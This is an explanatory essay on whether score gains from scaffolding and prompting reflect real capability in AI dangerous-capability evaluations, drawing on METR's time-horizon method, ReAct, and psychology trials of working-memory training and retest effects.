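# When gains from scaffolding and prompting count as real capability in AI evaluations

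## What a test score measures when a model works with prompts and tools

Developers, governments and independent laboratories test AI models by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Some of these tests look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen, and a high enough score can lead a developer to delay a release or tighten its security. But the same model can do well or badly on the same tasks depending on how the tester words the instructions, which software the model can use and how much computing power it can use. When a better set-up raises the score, the tester has to decide what the rise means. The old set-up may have hidden an ability the model already had, or the new one may help only with that test.

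### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The text it receives is the prompt, which may contain the task, general instructions, worked examples and a record of earlier steps. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine or a command line. The model can only write a request for a tool. The scaffold, the software around the model, reads the request, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. It supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory, and runs the model in a loop. Many authors call it a "harness". A model and a scaffold together make an agent.

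*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes how an agent's work is divided between the model and the scaffold. The model supplies language understanding, reasoning, planning and proposed actions. The scaffold determines what the model observes, which actions it may take, where the agent keeps its notes, and how it checks results and recovers from failures. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts even how the model's output is read, how malformed requests are handled and when the agent stops as choices made by the scaffold's builder.

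Testers can also change a model's weights and its inference budget, which is the number of tokens, or the time or money, it may use on a task. In an example protocol for testing autonomous AI, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates models, recommended a budget of at least twice what human labour on the same task would cost. Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the weights, by training the model further on chosen examples. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance by any of these means. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have.

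### One agent at work

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent simple enough to follow by hand. The agent used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with its weights unchanged. One set of tasks came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The scaffold allowed three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of the named article, or five similar names if no such article existed. "Lookup" returned the page's next sentence containing a given phrase. "Finish" submitted an answer.

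The researchers began the prompt with six worked examples they had written for the model to imitate. One starts with a question about the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. In a live run, the model writes the middle column.

| Turn | The model's part: a thought, then an action | The scaffold's part: what it does with the action |
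|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to find the area, then its elevation; searches for "Colorado orogeny" | Adds the article's opening to the prompt, which has nothing on the eastern sector |
| 2 | Notes the gap; looks up "eastern sector" | Adds a sentence placing the eastern sector in the High Plains |
| 3 | Searches for "High Plains" | Adds a notice that the name covers two distinct regions |
| 4 | Chooses the American one and searches for it | Adds the opening of that article |
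| 5 | Takes from it a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet and finishes | Ends the run and hands over the answer for scoring |

The model produces the plan and the search terms and determines when to stop. Yao and colleagues set everything else before any run began, including a limit of seven steps. They deliberately made the search tool weaker than the best retrieval systems of the time so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page. In one version, if seven steps brought no answer, the scaffold had the model reason from memory many times and took the most common result. This fallback raised the share of questions the unchanged model answered correctly from 27.4% to 35.1%.

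It can be hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold caused even a single failure. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. A better search engine would presumably have prevented some of those search failures, but so would better search terms from the model. Scaffolds also don't help every model equally. On two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct-style prompting did worst of the four methods they compared, but ReAct did best after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs.

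### From a score to a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help people do, something seriously harmful. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish with the money, expertise and equipment they already have. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but its user would still need centrifuges.

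Evaluators can seldom test the harm itself, so they test substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators identify a route to harm, work out which lesser abilities would appear before the dangerous one, design tasks that require those abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions in place. Elicitation is the attempt to get the model to succeed, and if that attempt is half-hearted, neither the test result nor the decision based on it is reliable.

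The METR protocol shows how a set of results can become one number. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person: one to four minutes at level 0, four to sixteen at level 1, and so on, each level four times as long as the one below. The evaluator averages the agent's success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get a total, L. The agent's time horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60.

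An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at levels 0 to 4, and on none above, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. The evaluator then adjusts the score for improvements that more elicitation or a larger model could plausibly bring, and compares the adjusted figure with thresholds that stand for particular precautions. The score also varies by chance, since the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a developer needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval includes that threshold, METR's rule is to either run the tasks again, with a statistical correction for repeated testing, or treat the model as above the threshold.

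Now suppose a new scaffold lifts success on level 3, the tasks of one to four hours, from 50% to 85% and changes nothing else. L rises to 3.69 and the horizon to about 2.8 hours. If the threshold is two hours, the model has crossed it without any change to its weights. Whether the developer should react depends on whether the scaffold would also help with the work a real attack requires, or only with the tasks in METR's collection.

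### Three questions put to one score

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies use them to see whether it can take over a job, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. Readers of a score mix together at least three questions.

One thing a test score can measure is how good the model is. A researcher who compares two models, or follows progress from year to year, wants to credit the difference to the models, and cannot do so if each ran in a different scaffold. Holding the scaffold constant helps, but an identical prompt can put one model at a disadvantage. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results from a prompt that works badly for a model are little evidence of what it could do with a suitable one. The paper is guidance from the International Network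 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

A score can also measure how good the whole system is. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and model working together. A firm that buys a coding agent has little reason to care which of the two accounts for its performance. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the only well-defined reading of a single agent score, because the others need experiments that separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. That seems right for a score reported on its own.

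For dangerous capabilities, the main question is usually what could be achieved by a determined user, who picks the scaffold and may spend months improving it. The AI Security Institute stresses how much malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing. One way to handle this variation is to have a team of testers stand in for the attackers. According to the essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, this works if the team is more capable than the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors probably outdo the likely pool of lone terrorists, but they do not outdo the whole community of open-source developers, whose published methods keep improving.

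The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for extrapolating elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant actors. The resulting measurement is always partly an estimate, because nobody can try every scaffold that a user might build.

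The same test results can give very different answers depending on whether the question is how often a model succeeds every time or how often it succeeds at least once. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three, which is the relevant figure for a business whose customers expect it to work every time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts is about 98%, which matters more to an attacker who can recognise a success and loses little by failing.

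### Too little elicitation, or too much fitting

Evaluators can err in two directions, according to the International Network's guidance. They may underestimate abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings, or they may overfit the elicitation, so that it suits the particular test items and little else.

Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In the elicitation guidelines that accompany its protocol, METR (2024) gives the example of a scaffold that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions. METR calls this a spurious failure, meaning one that has nothing to do with underlying ability and that a simple fix removes on nearly all tasks. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* reports that Anthropic acknowledged omitting basic techniques from some of its evaluations, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps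 before it answers, but believed the effect was small. Low scores are weak reassurance in any case, since *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

The opposite error is to report an ability that does not exist away from the test. ReAct was an early disputed case. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues gave the model one or two worked examples, and it scored 34 percentage points higher than systems trained on thousands of games. They credited the combination of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that varied parts of the prompts, and attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems. Even replacing words with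 synonyms could reduce performance. The model did solve the games, but its score was poor evidence that it could plan household tasks without a near-identical worked example.

The standard precaution is to improve the scaffold on a development set of tasks and take the final measurement on a held-out set that the builders have not seen. The International Network counts failing to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Separation is only a partial safeguard, because held-out tasks from the same test share its format and conventions, and a scaffold can fit those too.

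Evaluators who fix every spurious failure avoid underestimating the model, but METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that they will overestimate it if they mistake real failures for spurious ones. Missing a danger can lead to the release of a harmful model, while a false alarm may cause only a delay. For that reason, METR suggested cautious thresholds in 2024, with a pause for more thorough testing as the usual response to crossing one. False alarms still do some harm, because a developer that restricts a model over an ability that appears only in one test has reason to doubt the next warning.

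Psychologists have long argued over a similar problem in people. Someone who plays a memory game every day for a month will probably get better at it, but the rising score does not show whether their memory has improved or they have only learned the game. Transfer, which is improvement on tasks the player did not practise, would distinguish the two. Transfer is near when the new task resembles the old one and far when it does not. With AI agents, a gain is broad if it also appears on varied tasks for which nobody tuned the scaffold or prompt, and test-specific if it is confined to the test, or the kind of test, for which somebody did. The parallel is imperfect because practice changes the player's brain, whereas a new scaffold contains what the engineers learned from their own practice and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

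## What trials of brain training found

Most research on memory games concerns working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while doing something with them, as when adding two long numbers without paper. People with a good working memory tend to have high fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence. If a small working memory limits people's reasoning, enlarging it through practice should raise their intelligence. But the correlation could have another cause, such as some people trying harder on every test. Researchers can test this by training people's working memory and measuring whether their reasoning improves.

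### Memory practice and fluid intelligence

In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues reported that training working memory improves fluid intelligence. In their exercise, the dual n-back, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter, and a new pair follows every few seconds. The player presses a key whenever the square's position or the letter matches the one n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the third letter is a match. The program raises n after a good round and lowers it after a poor one, so the exercise stays hard as the player improves.

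Four groups of young adults practised for about 25 minutes a day, over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Before and after the training, they took a reasoning test of visual patterns with a missing piece. The trained groups improved more than people who took the tests without training, and the gain grew with the number of days. "The more training, the more improvement in fluid intelligence," Jaeggi said in the University of Michigan's *Brain-training to improve memory boosts fluid intelligence* (2008).

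Studies of this kind usually report an effect size, which makes results from different tests comparable:

effect size = (average of the trained group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far people's scores spread around the average. On most IQ tests it is 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 would mean a 3-point advantage over the comparison group. When people take a test before and after training, the averages in the formula are usually average gains. The 2008 effect was 0.68, or about ten IQ points, which is a large gain from a few hours of practice.

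That figure comes from a 2013 paper by Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. They found that the result combined four small studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group. The 8-day study used a different reasoning test from the others. The 12-day and 17-day groups had ten minutes for their test, and the 19-day group had twenty. The groups therefore differed in more than training length, which weakens the claim that more days of training brought more intelligence. Analyzed separately, two of the four studies showed transfer to reasoning.

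Jaeggi's team had meanwhile run a larger follow-up. On one reasoning test, people who practised the dual n-back gained 0.98 standard deviations and untrained people gained 0.10. On another test of the same type, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, too close to rule out chance. Here too the untrained group had done nothing between the initial and final testing, so they had no reason to expect improvement, unlike the trained group, who had just put in weeks of effort.

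### Two open letters and a review

Several commercial programs, including Lumosity, adopted the dual n-back after the 2008 paper, before the question was settled. *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) cites a market researcher's estimate that sales of digital products for testing or training the brain grew from $210 million in 2005 to $1.3 billion in 2013.

In October 2014 more than 70 psychologists and neuroscientists signed an open letter, issued by the Stanford Center on Longevity and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, objecting to the claim that brain games offer a scientifically grounded way to slow or reverse cognitive decline. Two months later 133 scientists and therapists replied in a letter that cited dozens of randomized trials. They wrote that some kinds of training improve cognition "in ways that generalize to everyday life". Both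 groups agreed that the industry often exaggerates in its advertising.

Simons and colleagues suspected that the signatories were applying different standards to the same literature. They listed good practices for training studies and checked every peer-reviewed trial that the leading companies cited on their websites, assuming that companies would cite their best evidence. They found extensive evidence that people improve on the tasks they train, less evidence that they improve on closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve on distant tasks or in everyday thinking. None of the trials followed all the listed practices.

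In January 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission charged the maker of Lumosity with deceptive advertising, and the company settled by paying $2 million of a $50 million judgment. Under the settlement, the company must support any future claim that its games help at school, at work or against ageing with randomized, adequately controlled trials that keep participants and testers unaware of who is in which group as far as practicable.

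### Effects by distance from the trained task

In their 2016 meta-analysis *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme also found a pattern of strong, weaker and barely detectable effects. They pooled 87 publications, with 145 comparisons between a trained group and a control group. The table gives their results as Hagemann and colleagues summarise them. The last column converts each effect size to a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and 50% would mean no effect.

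| Kind of task | Effect size | Share of the comparison group that the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task or a very similar one | about 0.8 | 79% |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 62% |
| Tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | under 0.1 | under 54% |

The result in the bottom row depends heavily on the quality of the studies. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2017) describes how Melby-Lervåg and her co-authors sorted the comparisons by study design. Small studies and those whose control group did nothing showed significant gains in nonverbal reasoning. In the 34 comparisons that had at least 20 people per group and gave the control group some other activity, the average effect was 0.01.

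Four of the five largest effects on reasoning came from studies in which the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose. The formula for effect size counts that fall as a benefit of training, although training one group presumably doesn't lower another group's scores. The meta-analysis also found no significant relation between gains in working memory and gains in reasoning. If training raised intelligence by enlarging working memory, the people whose working memory improved most should have gained most in reasoning.

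*Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* (Ripp, Emch and colleagues, 2022) mentions a less negative pooled analysis, which found a small but significant effect on the fluid intelligence of healthy young adults. According to Clark and colleagues, that effect also depended on the comparison, at 0.44 against untreated controls and 0.06 against treated ones.

The evidence for the middle row of the table has held up better. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomized trials and found an average improvement in working memory of 0.335. The training methods included mindfulness, exercise and video games as well as memory exercises, and none did better than the others. Even this effect may be narrower than it looks. Ripp and colleagues note that recent meta-analyses found much larger gains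 on untrained tasks very like the exercise than on other working-memory tasks. Someone who has practised the n-back with letters, for example, will do well on an n-back with pictures, and an average over "working-memory tasks" can combine such similar tasks with less similar ones.

Research on video games shows how badly a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Syed and colleagues describe three meta-analyses on the subject. Across 98 studies, people who already played video games did better on memory and spatial tests than people who did not, but in 63 studies that trained people on games, the training had almost no effect on general cognitive ability. People with good spatial skills may be more likely to take up gaming in the first place.

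### One trial with two control groups

Clark and colleagues designed a trial to avoid the weaknesses of the early studies. They recruited healthy adults aged 18 to 40 through posters and randomly assigned them to three groups. The final analysis included 25 people who trained working memory, 24 who trained processing speed and 27 who had no training.

Both training groups played Lumosity games for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for six weeks. The working-memory group played two matching games, with n fixed at 2 and 3, and a version of the dual n-back in which silhouettes appear at apartment windows and speak letters. The speed group only had to compare each shape with the one just before it, as fast as possible. The speed games were an active control, which takes similar time and effort and involves the same contact with researchers but gives working memory little exercise. Participants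 did not know which program was under study. Before, during and after training, they rated their motivation and how much they expected to improve. The two groups began with almost identical ratings, and as the games became repetitive, motivation fell at about the same rate in both.

All participants took a long set of tests before and after the six weeks, including eight parts of a standard IQ test, two other reasoning tests and two other working memory tests. On most of the tests, they answered the odd-numbered questions the first time and the even-numbered ones the second time, so that nobody could benefit from remembering an answer.

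People became much better at the games. In the dual n-back, the average player went from matching 1.8 steps back to 5.5. The speed group cut its reaction times by 0.28 to 0.59 seconds, depending on the game. Scores also rose on several of the other tests, including both additional reasoning tests. But they rose about equally in all three groups, including the untrained one, which suggests that the rise came from taking such tests a second time. If the researchers had tested only the people who trained working memory, they might have mistaken this rise for a benefit of training.

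No test showed a significant difference between the groups' gains. A non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the data are too weak to detect one, so Clark and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were between 1.06 and 9.09 times as likely if training made no difference as if it did. All but two tests had factors above 3, which by convention is substantial evidence.

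The trial was still small. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34, and that a proper test would have needed 108 people per group. More than a fifth of the people assigned to each training program dropped out. Two people who could not tolerate the brain scans that came with the training moved to the no-training group, which slightly undermined the random assignment.

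This trial alone could have missed a modest benefit, but other trials like it had similar results. Redick and colleagues trained one group on the dual n-back and another on a visual search game for 20 sessions, and compared both with an untrained group. They found no transfer to any of 17 tests, although they calculated a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The trial's weakness was that it assigned people to groups only partly at random. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013) had their active control group practice tracking moving objects. Each training group improved greatly on its own exercise, and the advantage lasted at least six months, but neither improved more than untrained people on anything else. On one reasoning test, the object-trackers gained more than the people who had trained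 their memory, probably by chance.

Ripp and colleagues also looked for changes in the brain. They had 55 people aged 50 to 64 practise for eight weeks, half on an n-back task that grew harder and half on one that stayed easy. Neither the cognitive tests nor the scans showed any effect of the harder training. The researchers suggest that participants learned better ways of doing the exercise without increasing their working memory.

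Together, these trials make an effect as large as the one reported in 2008 very unlikely. A very small effect is still possible, but the average across the better-designed comparisons was 0.01, so any gain is probably too small to notice.

### The case for speed training

All of this evidence concerns working memory, and defenders of brain training can fairly reply that other exercises might do better. Posit Science, whose training program is based largely on speed and accuracy exercises, published a reply to Simons and colleagues on its BrainHQ website. The writer works for the company, owns a small part of it and co-authored IMPACT, one of the trials under review. He accuses the reviewers of basic factual errors. For example, they criticized IMPACT for not naming its main outcome in advance, but he says the trial's paper names it on the first page.

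He also argues that no trial could meet the reviewers' standard for a control activity, which must feel just like the real training but be unable to improve cognition. Researchers had already used crosswords, adult education courses and video games as controls. Some of these may be beneficial themselves, in which case comparing training with them would understate its benefit. He also objects to judging studies one by one when they support each other. Speed training, he writes, improved the speed of everyday tasks in four randomized trials and reduced car crashes among older drivers.

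The complaint about impossible standards is hard to reconcile with the working-memory trials. The control activities, Clark's speed games and Redick's visual search, came close to what the reviewers asked for, and both trials also had untrained groups, which would have shown any benefit that the control activity hid. The BrainHQ reply also includes the general argument that training changes the brain, the brain produces thought, and so training can improve thought. That is true of all learning, including learning that helps with only one game. Simons and colleagues had already made this point, calling the appeal to neuroscience a "veneer" over the claim that practising one task improves another. But the results on driving and everyday tasks are different, because they concern things that people want to do better.

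Researchers in the ACTIVE trial, which began in 1998, randomly assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over to four groups. One group learned memory techniques, another practised finding the pattern in a series, and a third did speed training, which involved picking out objects shown on a computer screen for shorter and shorter times. Each of these groups had up to ten sessions of a little over an hour, over five or six weeks. The fourth group had no training and no contact beyond the tests. The researchers then randomly chose some of the trained participants who had completed at least eight sessions to receive booster sessions about one and three years later.

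*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, February 2026) followed 2,021 of the participants through the records of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, to see who had been diagnosed with dementia by the end of 2019. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026), 239 of 491 people (49%) in the untrained group had been diagnosed, compared with 105 of 264 (40%) among those who had speed training with boosters.

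The table shows hazard ratios, which compare the rate of new diagnoses in each trained group with the rate in the untrained group. A ratio of 0.75 means the trained group's rate was 25% lower. The 95% confidence interval is in brackets, and a result is statistically significant if that interval excludes 1.

| Training | Everyone assigned to it | With booster sessions | Without booster sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
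| Speed | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |
| Memory | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) | 0.84 (0.66–1.06) |
| Reasoning | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |

Only speed training with boosters made a significant difference. When participants were compared by the training they were originally assigned, the three kinds of training had almost the same results, and none had a significant effect. The evidence for speed training therefore comes from one of six subgroups that Coe and colleagues compared with the untrained participants. The boosters were part of the trial's original design, but the public plan for this analysis did not mention them, which the researchers describe as an oversight.

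People in the booster groups had also attended at least eight sessions, whereas the untrained group included people who might not have done so. This difference could affect the comparison, because among all the trained participants, 52% of those who completed fewer than eight sessions later had a dementia diagnosis, against 43% of those who completed eight or more. A fairer comparison is between people who received boosters after speed training and people who qualified for boosters but were not randomly chosen to receive them. The ratio is then 0.81, with a range of 0.66 to 1.00, which is borderline significant.

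The trial also had no purpose-built active control. Regular meetings in a small group might have had lasting effects on people's habits, though expecting to benefit seems unlikely on its own to prevent a diagnosis 15 years later. The memory and reasoning groups had similar meetings, so they can partly serve as an active control. Their ratios with boosters, 0.86 and 0.83, are not far from the speed group's 0.75, and the ranges overlap widely. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in Posit Science, which sells the speed-training software.

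Still, a randomized trial with a 20-year follow-up through independent medical records is better evidence than most studies in this field provide. An earlier analysis of the same trial also found less dementia at ten years after speed training. Speed training with boosters may plausibly delay dementia, but establishing this would require a new trial with that comparison as its declared main outcome.

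### What a convincing trial needs

Researchers on both sides of the dispute agree on much of the advice about how to design trials, and most of it applies to any claim that an intervention has raised a general ability.

An untrained control group shows how much scores rise from taking the test twice, while an active control group shows how much they rise from effort, attention and regular practice at something. Redick and colleagues decided in advance how to interpret each outcome. If only the memory group had improved more than the untrained group, they would have attributed the gain to the memory exercise. If both training groups had improved more than the untrained group by the same amount, the gain could have been a placebo effect. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an active control is another scaffold with the same inference budget, because extra tokens can raise a score however the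 scaffold uses them.

A trial also needs several tests for each ability, since no test measures only one ability. A score on pattern puzzles depends on both reasoning and knowing how such puzzles tend to work. Redick's team used eight tests of fluid intelligence, some with shapes and others with words or numbers. If training had raised intelligence, scores on most of the eight should have risen together. However, with 20 tests and the usual 5% threshold, one will on average look significant by luck. Researchers can guard against this by naming the main outcome beforehand, or by merging the tests of one ability into a single score, as Redick's team did.

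Groups should have the same expectations, because expectations affect what people report and perhaps how hard they try. Redick and colleagues did not tell participants that they were in a training study. Even so, 10 of the 23 dual n-back players who answered the question said the study had changed how they went about daily activities, compared with 5 of the 49 other participants. Some wrote that they now concentrated better in class or remembered orders better at work. Their test scores had improved no more than anyone else's. In tests of AI agents, the engineers' expectations are the concern, because people tend to debug their own new scaffold more patiently than the old one they compare it with.

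Real-world outcomes, such as car crashes or diagnoses, are the best protection against mistaking skill at a test for something useful, but they are slow to appear and have many causes. In ACTIVE, participants in the speed group discussed how divided attention matters in driving, and Coe and colleagues cite a finding that these participants later caused fewer collisions. Their attention may have improved, or the discussions may have made them more careful drivers. Either change would benefit the drivers, but a psychologist who wants to know whether an ability has grown would also need ability tests. Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities can seldom test the harm itself, so they have to rely much more on the variety of their tests.

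## What a rise in a test score can consist of

People usually score higher the second time they take an ability test, even without training in between. Four meta-analyses put the average gain at between 0.23 and 0.42 standard deviations, or roughly three to six IQ points, according to Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*. Psychologists have therefore had to explain how a score can rise when the underlying ability may not have changed, and their explanations apply fairly well to AI agents.

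### Three causes of a higher score

In 2007 the psychologists Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad sorted the explanations for a higher score on a retest into three groups, which Scharfen and colleagues summarise. The person's ability may have increased. Something irrelevant to the ability, such as anxiety or unfamiliarity with the kind of question, may have lowered the first score and then eased. Or the person may have picked up skills that help on that test in particular, or remembered some of its answers.

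*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* (Fehringer, 2023) explains that how far to trust a person's second test score depends on why it rose. If the person's ability has grown, the second score is as good a measure as the first. If confusion about the test has cleared up, the second score is a better measure, because the first was too low. If the person has learned tricks, the second score is a worse measure. Changes to a scaffold can raise an AI system's score in three corresponding ways.

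| Cause of the gain | In a person | In an AI agent | The new score as a measure of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ability | Learns to reason better | A planning step has the model divide a long task into parts and check each one | As good as the old one |
| An obstacle removed | Is no longer nervous or confused by the instructions | A repaired output format stops the scorer from rejecting correct answers | Better |
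| Test-specific skill | Remembers answers or learns the test's usual patterns | A playbook lists hints for one benchmark's recurring tasks | Worse |

The planning step's place in the top row is provisional, because it may actually be a playbook if its builders worded it around the tasks of one benchmark. The repaired format deals with what METR calls a spurious failure.

Scharfen and colleagues doubt that increased ability explains most retest gains, because retesting often changes how well a test measures what it should. They found more support for the other two causes. People also gain more when a retest repeats the same questions than when it uses new ones of equal difficulty, presumably because they remember some answers.

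A test score can rise for several reasons at once. Fehringer gave 141 people a spatial test made of pictures of cubes, in which the same method solves every puzzle at a given difficulty level. People became more accurate as they worked through each level. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the parts of the picture that mattered, which is a strategy for that test. They also became faster and more confident, which suggests growing familiarity.

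Fehringer adds that the same mechanism can fall under different causes depending on what the test is meant to measure. Remembering answers is the ability that a Russian vocabulary test measures, but it distorts the results of a spatial thinking test. Likewise, notes on one brand of server software would be legitimate preparation for a test of whether an agent can break into servers running that software, but they would be test-specific help on a test of its general hacking ability. Evaluators therefore have to specify which ability they are testing before they can classify a gain.

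### Which tests should rise together

One test cannot separate these causes, but several tests often can. Psychologists use a simple model of the score on each test:

score = loading × common ability + part specific to the test + error.

The common ability is whatever all the tests draw on. A test's loading says how strongly its scores depend on that ability, and researchers estimate it from how closely scores on the different tests go together across many test-takers. The error is luck on the day. For the same agent before and after a change of scaffold, the equation becomes

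gain = loading × rise in common ability + change in the specific part + luck.

The invented figures below show what each cause would do to three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| What changed | Gain on test 1 | Gain on test 2 | Gain on test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ability rises by 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A repair to a format that had been costing 5 points on tests 2 and 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
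| A playbook for test 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A rise in ability raises the score on every test in proportion to the test's loading on that ability. Repairing a fault raises scores on whichever tests the fault affected, regardless of their loadings. A playbook written for one test raises the score on that test. A lucky run raises a score at random, and the gain disappears when the evaluator repeats the run. These patterns can overlap. Repairing a format fault that affected every test would produce a broad gain much like a rise in ability, so an evaluator would also have to read the failed runs to see what had gone wrong.

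Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used a model of this kind to ask what schooling improves. Earlier work had made a good case that schooling raises IQ scores. When Norway lengthened compulsory education from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts, each extra year added an estimated 3.7 points to young men's scores. But an IQ score combines results from many subtests, so it can rise because pupils have become more intelligent in general or because they have learned a few specific things, such as vocabulary.

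The researchers had data on 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all were invited to take ten varied tests at about 70. Children who do well at 11 tend to stay at school longer, so the analysis adjusted for the early score. It then compared three accounts of the remaining link between schooling and later results. In the first, schooling acts only on the common ability, which psychologists call *g*, and so raises scores on all ten tests in proportion to their loadings on *g*. The second adds a further benefit on particular tests. In the third, schooling acts on particular tests and does not affect *g*.

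The last account fitted best. Schooling was directly linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to a test of remembering stories. The three tests without a direct link all measured working memory. This evidence is only suggestive, because all three accounts fitted the data well, the best one was only slightly better in one of the checks, and nobody had randomly assigned these people to more or less schooling.

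Even so, the study is a useful warning about how to interpret broad gains, such as a gain on seven tests out of ten. Breadth is good evidence that a gain is not specific to one test, but improvements in several separate skills could produce it without a rise in one underlying ability. For example, a scaffold with a search engine, a calculator and a code checker might raise many scores for three unrelated reasons.

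### Uneven gains can still be real

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Some researchers have dismissed it as "hollow" because the gains on different subtests are not proportional to their loadings on *g*. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To g or Not to g?*, using the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, collected between 1957 and 1999. They extended the equation above with terms for a child's date of birth and the edition of the test. If the whole rise had come through *g*, these terms should have made no difference to individual subtests.

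They made a difference to eight of the eleven subtests. On Coding, a subtest of quick symbol-matching, children gained the equivalent of about 3 IQ points a decade more than the general rise would predict, and on vocabulary about 3 fewer. The model with a single common ability fitted rather badly, with about 0.62 on a measure where researchers usually look for more than 0.95, so the exact deviations deserve some caution.

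Giangrande and colleagues nevertheless reject the word "hollow". They point out that iodine deficiency and brain injuries also affect some abilities more than others, and people still consider that harm real. They also argue that *g* is a statistical summary of intelligence, not intelligence itself. This seems right. A scaffold that improves an agent's results on every hacking test and nothing else has not made the agent generally more capable, but a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to measure hacking. The common ability in the equation should therefore be the ability under evaluation, and the tests should cover a variety of tasks that require it.

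Estimating the loadings is harder for AI than for people. Researchers have applied similar statistics to populations of AI systems, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) objects that the results depend on which systems are in the sample. Adding a few strong models changes the estimated ability of all the others, even though they are the same models as before. The samples are also small and include many closely related models.

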